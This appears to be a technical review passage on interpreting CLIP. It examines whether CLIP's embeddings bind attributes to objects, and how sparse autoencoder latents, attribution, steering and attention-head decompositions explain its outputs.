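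*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) repeated this test on computer-generated scenes with two objects, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, which shows simple coloured shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, which shows animals with different attributes.

CLIP's training does little to teach it which attribute belongs to which object, because a batch rarely contains the same caption with its attributes swapped. In most batches, detecting which objects and attributes are present is enough to match images to their captions.

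But the test compares a picture with a caption, so it can fail either because the embeddings don't contain the binding or because the image and text encoders represent it differently.

### Binding within one modality

To separate these explanations, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on images and on texts separately. Each probe answered one question, such as "What colour is the cube?", from the embedding of a two-object scene. They also looked for a matrix A that would make the two modalities agree. It multiplies each text embedding before the comparison with the picture, so the score becomes

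$$f(x)\cdot A\,g(t),$$

where f and g are CLIP's encoders, which stay unchanged. A starts as the identity matrix, and training uses captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers.

| Dataset | Image probes | Text probes | Swapped captions, CLIP | Swapped captions, with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

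(All figures are accuracies on test data. PUG:SPAR is an earlier version of PUG:SPARE in which an object's position gives away its attribute.)

The paper compares the probes with a chance level of 0.12 for eight colours. That baseline is too low, because a bag of words still reveals which two colours are present, so a probe could guess between them. Koishigarina and colleagues provide a better baseline by training encoders to recognise the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for texts. Probes on CLIP's embeddings score higher, but for texts the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 0.12 suggests.

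A short argument shows why scores near 1 are nevertheless strong evidence. Suppose each colour and each shape adds its own vector to the embedding, and that this vector may depend on whether the object comes first or second. A linear probe should give a positive score if the cube is red and a negative one if it is blue. Consider these four scenes:

- red cube, blue sphere
- blue sphere, red cube
- blue cube, red sphere
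- red sphere, blue cube

A linear probe should give the first two scenes positive scores and the last two negative ones. Each pair contains red, blue, cube and sphere once in each position, so if an embedding were only a sum of colours and shapes, the two pairs would have the same total score. This is impossible if one pair's scores are both positive and the other's are both negative, so the probe could get at most three of the four scenes right. CLIP's embeddings must contain something beyond such a sum.

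Koishigarina and colleagues also used a search task from psychology. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in pictures with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification stayed at chance.

They argue that adding the red sphere would hardly change a bag of words. This is true if the bag records only which words are present, but not if it also records amounts. Without the red sphere, there are as many spheres as green things, and with it there is one more sphere than green things. A linear classifier could use that difference, though it would be small in a crowded picture. The two-object probes are better evidence, since a classifier can't solve that task from amounts alone.

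Probes also become less accurate as scenes contain more objects. For CLEVR images, accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, while for texts it stayed above 0.8.

### What the linear map recovers

The success of A means that both modalities contain the binding in a form that one matrix can align. The probes' directions support this, since the alignment raised the cosine similarities between the image and text probes from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

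However, the synthetic scenes are an easy case for a matrix because CLEVR has only 24 kinds of coloured shape. If their text vectors are linearly independent, a 768 × 768 matrix can map each one to any chosen image vector. It could therefore learn 24 separate mappings without any general rule for combining colours with shapes.

The test scenes don't rule this out. Koishigarina and colleagues say that each attribute–object binding pair appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They presumably mean combinations of two coloured objects, because a probe for the colour of cubes could hardly learn to answer "red" if its training set contained no red cubes.

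Results on ordinary photographs are more modest. On the attribute questions of ARO, a test of word order and composition, a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69. A matrix trained on CC3M, which resembles the test less closely, raised it to 0.68. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with the COCO matrix and to 0.68 with the CC3M matrix. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders were fine-tuned on swapped captions, scored 0.71 on ARO and 0.75 on SugarCrepe, only slightly better than the COCO matrix. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

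### An argument that CLIP cannot bind

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that CLIP's geometry makes binding impossible. According to the abstract, no CLIP-like space can handle any two of four things at once: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. The proofs support the narrower claim that a space that represents basic content can't also handle any of the other three.

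The argument about attribute binding has two steps. The first finds the best embedding for a picture of two objects, which should be similar to the embeddings of pictures of each object alone and dissimilar to those of pictures of everything else. If the vectors of all objects sum to roughly zero, the best embedding is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.

The second step adds attributes. A red car should stay close to an ordinary car but move towards the word "red". Kang and colleagues therefore write the picture of object x with attribute a as

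$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a),$$

where i(x) is the picture of x, t(a) is the embedding of the attribute's name and δ is small. If "red" suits cars and balls equally well, p is the same for both. The embedding of a red car and a black ball is then a sum of car, ball, red and black, and swapping the colours changes nothing.

This is the "red cube" example again. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the requirements that Kang and colleagues set out don't imply those premises. Their requirements are inequalities. For example, a picture of a red car must be more similar to "red" than a picture of a black car is. Many arrangements satisfy these inequalities, but the proof considers only the one in which an attribute adds the same vector to every object.

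A small change to that arrangement gives a counterexample. Let the squared length of each single-object embedding consist of 0.6 for an object direction, 0.3 for an attribute direction and 0.1 for a direction specific to the pair, all perpendicular to one another. The embedding of a scene is the rescaled sum of its two objects, as the first step demands. A red cube is still more similar to a blue cube (0.6) than to a red sphere (0.3), and it is more similar to "red" than a blue cube is. But the two scenes with swapped colours now have a cosine similarity of

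$$\frac{2\times0.6+2\times0.3}{2}=0.9,$$

so they are no longer identical. If captions have the same structure, the right one beats the swapped one by 0.1. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, this makes it about 22,000 times as probable.

Kang and colleagues considered deviations from their formula by adding random noise to simulated vectors, and found that the swapped scenes still had a cosine similarity of approximately 1. The simulation doesn't include a component that the model has learned for each pair, and vectors with a similarity of approximately 1 can still differ enough for CLIP to use the difference.

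The probe results also contradict the conclusion for CLIP itself. Linear probes distinguished swapped scenes almost perfectly, which would be impossible if the scenes had the same embedding. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues are wrong to rule out re-projecting CLIP's embeddings as a remedy, at least for attribute binding. The learned scorer they tested on ordinary embeddings stayed close to chance, but the test used spatial tasks.

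Their remedy keeps more information by comparing every word of a caption with every patch of the picture and passing the resulting table of similarities to a small network. Accuracy rose from 20% with CLIP to 40% on a CLEVR test of binding where guessing would give 25%, and from 63% to 96% on a test with naturally coloured objects. The table can show that "red" and "cube" match the same part of the picture, which a single vector can express only if the encoder has already combined the two.

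### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues used images from PUG:SPARE to measure how far the premises of the impossibility argument hold in CLIP ViT-B/32. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, and a vector for each concept, such as "red", in the same way. They then added these vectors to rebuild the embeddings. The table shows the share of variance explained when the averages take account of an object's position in the scene.

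| Encoder | Scenes from objects | Scenes from concepts | Objects from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CLIP, images | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Untrained, text | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Untrained, images | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The embedding of a scene is close to the sum of its objects' embeddings, so the first step of Kang and colleagues' argument is approximately right. The second step also describes most of the variance fairly well. But whole objects explain 8 percentage points more of the variance than separate concepts for text and 13 points more for images, and the information about which attribute belongs to which object must be in this difference.

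To confirm this, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from each scene and trained new probes on what was left. Probes for whole objects still scored 0.99 on text and 0.85 on images. Probes for single concepts fell to about 0.05, but this doesn't show that the concepts are gone, because subtracting every concept's average leaves little for a linear probe to detect, even if the colour is still present as part of a pair.

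Without any subtraction, probes on untrained encoders with random weights could still identify the objects in 60% of texts and 71% of images. Some binding information apparently survives in any network that mixes its inputs nonlinearly, so finding it with a probe doesn't show that it came from training.

### Replacing one object

If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, we should be able to replace an object by arithmetic. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector, added the vector of the same object with a different colour or shape, and searched for the scene nearest to the result. This is a stricter test than the edit from a ruby to a sapphire, because the other object in the scene must keep its attributes.

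The nearest scene was the intended one in every case on CLEVR and in 99% of cases on captions. These figures are from the main text and cover only scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. The appendix reports that retrieval accuracy fell to 38% on CLEVR, 14% on a flat version of CLEVR and 73% on captions when the two objects shared a concept, as a red cube and a red sphere do.

Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects interfere because they use the same directions. The embedding of a scene with two red objects may not contain twice as much of the red direction as the embedding of a scene with one. Subtracting a red cube at full strength would then also remove some of the sphere's red. Smaller edits often worked better in these scenes, which fits this explanation. If it is right, someone reading a sparse code could learn little from the weight on "red" about how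 many objects are red.

Most of these results come from synthetic scenes with two objects. On CLEVR scenes with three, the sum of objects explained 72% of the variance and the sum of concepts 67%. Uselis and colleagues also generated 625 pictures of patterned objects that look more natural, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. They compared the sum of objects with the correct scene, the same scene with its patterns swapped and two random scenes. It was nearest to the correct scene in 81% of cases. Ruling out only the random scenes and guessing between the other two would give 50%.

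### Is there a rule for combining concepts?

CLIP might have a general rule that combines "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube, or it might have a separate vector for each pair, with no simple pattern among them. A general rule would also work for pairs the model has never seen, and the image and text encoders could learn the same rule more easily than the same set of separate vectors.

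To look for a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from a list of each object's concepts. They tested the networks on scenes made only of objects left out of training. Existing probes then had to read the right concepts and objects from the predicted embeddings. The best results were as follows:

| Encoder | Concepts recognised | Objects recognised |
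|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, text | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DINOv2, images | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An object counts as recognised only if the probe ranks both objects in the scene above all others. A representation that contains only the four concepts doesn't distinguish the two correct pairs from the two swapped ones, and a random order of these four pairs would put the correct two first one time in six. The best scores for CLIP are therefore hardly better than a bag of words would get by chance. Two other prediction methods, based on decision trees, did no better.

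This suggests that CLIP has no simple rule, but the networks had few examples to learn one from. The image datasets contain only 24 or 96 different objects, so networks trained on half of them saw 12 or 48. However, Uselis and colleagues also tried training sets with up to 90% of the objects and chose the settings that performed best on the test data, which should have helped the networks.

They then trained their own models from scratch, with two encoders and cosine similarity as in CLIP. The inputs were lists of symbols standing for objects and their attributes, and a later version used images. With 400 possible objects, models trained on about half of them learned to recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough, and with 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. These results contradict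 the claim that a space with CLIP's geometry can't bind attributes to objects.

Uselis and colleagues emphasise the amount of data, but their training also differed from CLIP's by including objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers, so the models had to learn binding to reduce the loss. An experiment without these swaps is needed to tell whether broad coverage alone would be enough. Web captions are also unlikely to cover 30% of all possible pairs, since people almost never write about unusual ones such as tartan cellos.

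### Multiplying instead of adding

The models that learned to bind were well described by a formula that multiplies concept vectors entry by entry as well as adding them. For one object, its simplest version is

$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{cube}},$$

where ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. As an invented example, let red and cube both have the v-vector (1, −1), and let blue and sphere both have (1, 1). The products for the two scenes are

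$$\text{red cube, blue sphere:}\quad(1,1)+(1,1)=(2,2),$$

$$\text{blue cube, red sphere:}\quad(1,-1)+(1,-1)=(2,-2).$$

The sums now differ, although the model stores only one v-vector per concept and none for pairs. It can apply the same rule to unseen combinations. A version that multiplies the concepts of both objects together usually fitted even better. Across about 500 trained models, those that recognised unseen objects more accurately also fitted this formula better. On CLIP and DINOv2, the formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

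A model with such a rule might bind well and still be hard to interpret with a dictionary. In the example, the second entry of the product is positive for red cubes and blue spheres and negative for blue cubes and red spheres. An SAE could learn an atom for this entry that carries information about binding, but nobody could name a concept from the atom's top pictures. The SAE could instead learn a separate atom for every pair, but the dictionary would then be less compact than the rule.

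### What a list of atoms can say about several objects

A sparse code can show which concepts are probably present in a scene, because those concepts account for most of the embedding. It can also show which attribute belongs to which object if the dictionary has an atom for that pair and someone has checked that the atom stays off when the attributes are swapped. The atom's name isn't enough, because an atom named "red umbrella" might also activate for a blue umbrella next to a red car.

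Without a pair atom such as "red apple", the code doesn't specify which attribute belongs to which object. A reader who sees "red", "green", "apple" and "grass" may still feel sure that the image shows a red apple on green grass. That inference relies on what apples and grass usually look like, and it would be wrong for an image of a green apple on a red cloth with some grass behind it.

The code also can't show that CLIP failed to encode the binding, because the information may be in the part of the embedding that the atoms don't reconstruct. In Uselis and colleagues' scenes, the difference between objects and separate concepts was 13% of the variance for images. The SAEs that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained on the same size of CLIP left 14% to 22% of the variance unexplained with 20 active atoms. The data were different, but an SAE could evidently lose all the binding and still have a good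 reconstruction score. Zero-shot classification of single objects would hardly reveal the loss.

For a picture with several objects, it may be better to find each object first and decompose a separate crop of it. If a crop contains only the cube, "red" and "cube" in its code almost certainly belong together. To test whether a code for the whole picture keeps the binding, one could run Koishigarina and colleagues' probes on both the SAE's reconstructions and the original embeddings, and compare their accuracy.

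## Do the atoms explain what CLIP does?

Saying that a latent stands for umbrellas can mean that it is active when a picture shows an umbrella. It can also mean that CLIP's output depends on the latent, so that removing the latent would make the picture match "a photo of an umbrella" less well. Editing pictures to add or remove one object tests only whether the latent detects that object.

A latent can pass one test and fail the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores language model latents on both. The input score measures how well the words a latent's atom promotes match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well those words match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept.

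The two main ways to test whether the output depends on a latent are attribution and steering. Attribution estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output, while steering changes a latent's activation and records how the output changes. Deleting "glasses" from SpLiCE's codes and raising "bearded" in the gender classifier were simple cases of steering.

### Dividing a score among latents

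*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe et al., 2025) attributes CLIP's image–text scores to the latents of TopK SAEs. Each SAE decomposes the class token after the last transformer block, using 64 of its 30,000 latents per image. CLIP normalises this token and multiplies it by a matrix to get the final embedding, so each atom corresponds to a direction in the embedding space.

The relevance of latent j is the amount by which the score y would fall if its activation $a_j$ were zero, which they estimate from the gradient:

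$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\;a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If we leave out the normalisation and the matrix, and the atom $v_j$ and the text embedding t have length 1, this becomes

$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j}{\|x\|}\Big(v_j\cdot t-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\Big).$$

Discover-then-Name uses the product $v_j\cdot t$, known as the Logit Lens score, to name atoms. The second term corrects for the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores.

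Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a similarity of 0.25 to the text "umbrella", and a latent with an activation of 0.3 has an atom whose similarity is 0.5 to the text and 0.4 to the embedding. The latent's estimated relevance is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.12. Removing it would lower the embedding's similarity to the text from 0.25 to 0.11, a drop of 0.14, so the estimate is slightly too low. One could calculate the exact effect this close to the output by repeating the last step once for each of the 64 active latents. The gradient saves much more computation in earlier layers, where every removal requires another pass through the rest of the network.

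To test the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues removed the ten most relevant latents one after another and recorded how quickly the score fell. They also removed all the latents and put them back in order of relevance. The gradient method did well in both tests. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score worked about as well for removing latents but often worse for putting them back. Ranking latents by activation alone was unreliable. In the two largest models, some very active latents seemed to contribute nothing to the score or even to lower it, so the largest entry in a sparse code may matter little to the output.

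A latent can also be highly relevant to individual scores without influencing CLIP's decision. When CLIP chooses between the class texts $t$ and $t'$, the latent's contribution to the difference between their scores is proportional to $a_j\,v_j\cdot(t-t')$, which is zero if the latent raises both scores equally.

### Which dependences were unexpected?

Dreyer and colleagues looked for strongly active latents that matched none of the class names in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They found latents for clip art, scenes from computer games, watermarks, car logos and the letter O. CLIP evidently encodes these things. But the search used activation as a stand-in for relevance, so it doesn't show which scores depend on them.

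A second search did use relevance. For each ImageNet class, they calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every latent's relevance on about 200 pictures of that class. They then took pictures from other classes that also matched the class text well, and flagged a latent if

$$\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3 .$$

They inspected the flagged latents by hand and found 232 cases for CLIP ViT-B/16. In 76, the class name had several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine. Another 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", and 21 involved writing in the picture. The other 57 involved spurious correlations, meaning things that merely tend to occur with the class. They also tested 50 spurious correlations known from earlier work, but it is unclear from the paper whether the 57 include any of these.

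The manual inspection was necessary because the threshold is easy to exceed. If a latent has a relevance of 0.1 on two of 200 class pictures and zero on the rest, a new picture with a relevance of 0.1 lies ten standard deviations above the mean. The 232 cases also don't give an error rate, because a picture of a construction crane may match the text for the bird well and still match the text for its own class better.

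If an ambiguous word causes the problem, clearer text should help. The table shows how the wording of the class text changed the AUROC, the chance that a real example of the class scores higher than a misleading picture.

| Kind of case | Template ("an image of a …") | Fuller class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
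| Writing in the picture | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Rewording helped with words that have several meanings, which suggests that the problem there was in the text embedding. A latent for construction cranes that raises the score for "crane" is working correctly, even if the user meant the bird. Rewording didn't help with spurious correlations.

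Linear classifiers trained on image embeddings did better than text prompts on ambiguous words and writing, but worse on spurious correlations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to text prompts, since many of the misleading pictures were included in the test because a text prompt had scored them too highly.

### A classifier that relies on redness

The strongest evidence in *From What to How* comes from a melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues trained on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP. Two of the latents most relevant to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink colouring, which suggested that making a picture redder would push the classifier towards that answer.

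Making the pictures themselves redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The attribution had predicted the direction of the change, and this test of it did not require an SAE.

The paper describes the redness as a background artefact, but the edit doubled the red channel of the whole picture, including the lesion. The edit therefore shows that the classifier relies on colour, but not specifically on the colour of the background. Other latents may also have changed with the colour, so the fall of 20.6 points can't be attributed to the two latents alone.

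To fix this, they used one of the red latents to sort pictures into two groups, then added random amounts of the difference between the groups' average embeddings during training. The new classifier lost only 5.1 points on melanomas when the pictures became redder. Here, the latent helped find the problem and select examples, though the repair didn't use its atom as the direction.

### Steering inside the network

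Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the vectors that each of the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 passes to the next. An atom from an inner layer, such as layer 5, is a direction in that layer's vectors rather than in the final embedding, and the later layers can transform it differently for every picture. Researchers can't name it directly by finding the nearest text embedding, and changing it affects the output only through the remaining layers.

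The location where a latent is active in an image can be misleading about what activates it, because attention mixes information from across the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations in CLIP back to the patches that caused them, and these were often not the patches where the latent was active. One latent seemed to respond to open mouths, but its activation also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

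Joseph and colleagues measure steerability by setting a latent to a fixed strength on all patches and comparing CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. Written out as a sum over words, the score for latent f is

$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_n(w)-P_n(w)\big)^2,$$

where $P_n(w)$ is the probability of word w for picture n and $\tilde P_n(w)$ is its probability after the change. If the change moves nearly all the probability evenly onto k new words, their part of the score is 1/k. A latent counts as steerable above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words.

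The roughly 1,300 steerable latents mentioned earlier, 11% of those tested in the last layer, are the ones that passed this threshold. The score doesn't measure whether the promoted words belong together, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two synonyms. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The score also rises when words lose probability, not only when they gain it. If a word had a probability of 0.5 and the change spread that probability thinly over thousands of other words, the score would be about 0.25, although the latent hadn't steered CLIP towards anything.

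The test used a steering strength of 150, which was high enough that a further increase changed nothing. In the last layer, this happens because the atom overwhelms the rest of the vector and the normalisation that follows removes the vector's length. The output is then almost the same for every picture, and the result depends on which words lie closest to the projected atom. "Perfect" steering in that layer is therefore close to a Logit Lens score. It shows what the atom would do on its own, not how much CLIP depends on the latent at the strengths found in real pictures.

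### Suppressing latents on three benchmarks

To test whether steering is useful, Joseph and colleagues set to zero the latents that were more active on pictures with an unwanted cue. On CelebA, they suppressed latents for blonde hair while CLIP classified gender. With SAEs in layers 7 and 8, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Suppressing random latents had almost no effect.

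The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 faces, which would make the improvement six more correct answers. It's also the best result from several SAEs in each of 12 layers. When the other groups could lose up to four percentage points of accuracy, the best SAE reached 86.7% and the best set of neurons 80.6%, a more convincing difference. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% under the looser rule.

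The third test concerned typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else and CLIP classifies the picture by the word. Defense-Prefix, an earlier remedy, adds a learned token to the class text.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
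| Suppressed latents | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppressing latents works about as well as Defense-Prefix, and combining the two does best or ties for best on every set. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. CLIP clearly depends on something in these latents when it reads written words. But the edit removed 495 latents at once, including some chosen only because their atoms were similar to those of other latents, so it doesn't show what any single latent does.

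### Turning an edited code into a picture

Another way to inspect an edited embedding is to turn it back into an image. For the 2024 forum post *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas trained an SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings from a large OpenCLIP model. Daujotas then changed one or more latents, decoded the result into an embedding, and passed it to Kandinsky 2.2, which generates images from CLIP embeddings.

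To show the effect of a latent, Daujotas added it to the embedding of a standard template at 7.5 times its highest normal activation. The resulting pictures included an American robin, an object being held and three of something. A human rater judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 such pictures clearly showed the intended change. Users could also combine many edits, for example to transfer the subject of one photograph to another.

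Editing one latent at a time is awkward when several respond to different aspects of the same cat. A follow-up therefore used k-means clustering to group a picture's active latents by the direction of their atoms. It gave more weight to strongly active latents and used the largest number of groups that still left each with a minimum share of the total activation. A user could then adjust all the latents in the cat's group with one control.

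A picture of a robin shows that the edited embedding contains enough information for the generator to produce one. It doesn't show that everything in the picture came from the latent. The generator has learned what photographs look like, so it has to supply a pose, plumage and lighting, and may add a branch because robins often sit on branches. If the embedding is unlike any real one, the generator may also turn it into something plausible and hide the fact that the edit went too far. (One reader of the post found that edits tended to push the model well outside the range it could handle.)

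Image generators don't always produce a clean picture from an edited embedding. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering one generator from a white image tended to produce noisy pictures with ordinary SAE latents and better ones with an SAE adapted to named concepts.

Generating several pictures from the same edited embedding would help separate the embedding's contribution from the generator's. Details that change from picture to picture probably come from the generator, though it could also produce details that stay constant. Passing the pictures back through CLIP would show whether the edited latent is active for them and whether other latents changed. Neither test would establish that the latent affects which caption CLIP matches to an image.

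### Attention heads with text descriptions

Before SAEs became common for CLIP, researchers had already divided its embedding among parts of the network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from across the picture. Apart from some bookkeeping for normalisation, the image embedding is therefore

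$$x=c_0+\sum_l m_l+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{l,h,i},$$

where $c_0$ comes from the initial class token, $m_l$ from the other part of layer l (a small network called an MLP), and $c_{l,h,i}$ from head h of that layer looking at position i. To find out which terms matter, they replaced terms with their averages over many pictures. Doing this to all the MLP terms lowered the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect.

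These terms lie in the space that images and texts share, so they can be compared with text. The algorithm TextSpan starts with about 3,500 descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description along whose direction a head's output varies most across images, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Some heads specialise. The top descriptions for one included "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while those for others were mainly about colours, textures, numbers or places.

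Embeddings rebuilt from 60 descriptions per head reached 72.8% accuracy, but this is weak evidence for the descriptions. A head in ViT-L/14 can vary in at most 64 dimensions, so almost any 60 independent directions within its range would preserve most of its output. The comparison with fewer descriptions per head is more informative, and there the descriptions also gave higher accuracy than common words and random directions.

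Removing heads tests whether the output depends on them. On Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the heads related to location with their averages. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for ViT-L/14. The best of five trials with ten random heads reached 57.7%, so the choice of heads mattered, although part of the gain didn't depend on it. The improvement was smaller in the other two models.

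Splitting the sum by position instead of by head shows which parts of a picture contribute to a text score. This method correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers.

Unlike an SAE, the sum has no reconstruction error, but its terms are CLIP's existing parts, not atoms chosen to be sparse. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many heads have no single clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) gives a likely reason: there are far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to encode several. The method also measures only direct contributions. An early layer may matter a great deal because later layers use its output, even if replacing its own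 term in the sum with an average has little effect.

### What runs outside the dictionary

An SAE splits a vector x into its reconstruction $\hat x$ and an error ε, and both affect what CLIP does. For the final embedding, the difference between two class scores is proportional to

$$x\cdot(t-t')=\hat x\cdot(t-t')+\varepsilon\cdot(t-t').$$

The latents account only for the first term. Suppose the embedding has length 1, the SAE misses 15% of its squared length, and the two class text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the error pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the second term would typically have a magnitude of about 0.01. At CLIP's temperature, that would change the odds between the classes by a factor of about three. An error related to the classes could have a much larger effect.

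The error also tends to be larger for images than for text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 latents on COCO. With 32 active latents, the residual for CLIP ViT-B/32 was 0.33 for images and 0.20 for captions, and with 128 these fell to 0.22 and 0.14. Doubling the total number of latents reduced the residual much less than allowing more to be active. Zaigrajew and colleagues got their SAE's error below 10% of the variance, but their codes had about a thousand active latents.

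The missing part, or reconstruction error, may contain real concepts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error of SAEs trained on language models as a mixture of features the SAE hasn't learned, dense information that isn't a sparse sum, and errors the SAE introduces. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a feature can stably remain in the error if it varies widely while the dictionary's atoms are inactive, so training the same SAE for longer may not add it to the dictionary.

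Steering experiments can keep or drop the error. Daujotas found that dropping it lost aesthetic information and made the generated pictures worse, so Daujotas added it back when editing. The pictures therefore look better partly because of information that no latent describes. Joseph and colleagues apparently kept the error too, since suppressing random latents usually left the accuracy exactly the same. But an edit that keeps the error can't remove any information about blonde hair or written words that the error contains.

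An explanation that leaves out the reconstruction error describes a different model from CLIP. With Dhimoïla and colleagues' reconstructions, CLIP ViT-B/32 lost much of its accuracy on ImageNet, so many of its decisions had changed. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), by contrast, replacing inner vectors with reconstructions from only 10 or 50 latents improved CLIP's accuracy on satellite pictures and textures. This may be useful, but it also means that some decisions differ from the original model's. The steering method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) turns off when the SAE reconstructs the data poorly, because steering can then lower accuracy.

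Attribution could at least show how much of a score the latents leave unexplained. Dreyer and colleagues include the reconstruction error in their derivation as an extra component with an activation of 1, so the same formula gives its relevance, but they don't report the values. A more direct test would be to swap the errors of two images and keep their codes the same. If CLIP's predicted class changed, the prediction would have depended on something outside the dictionary.
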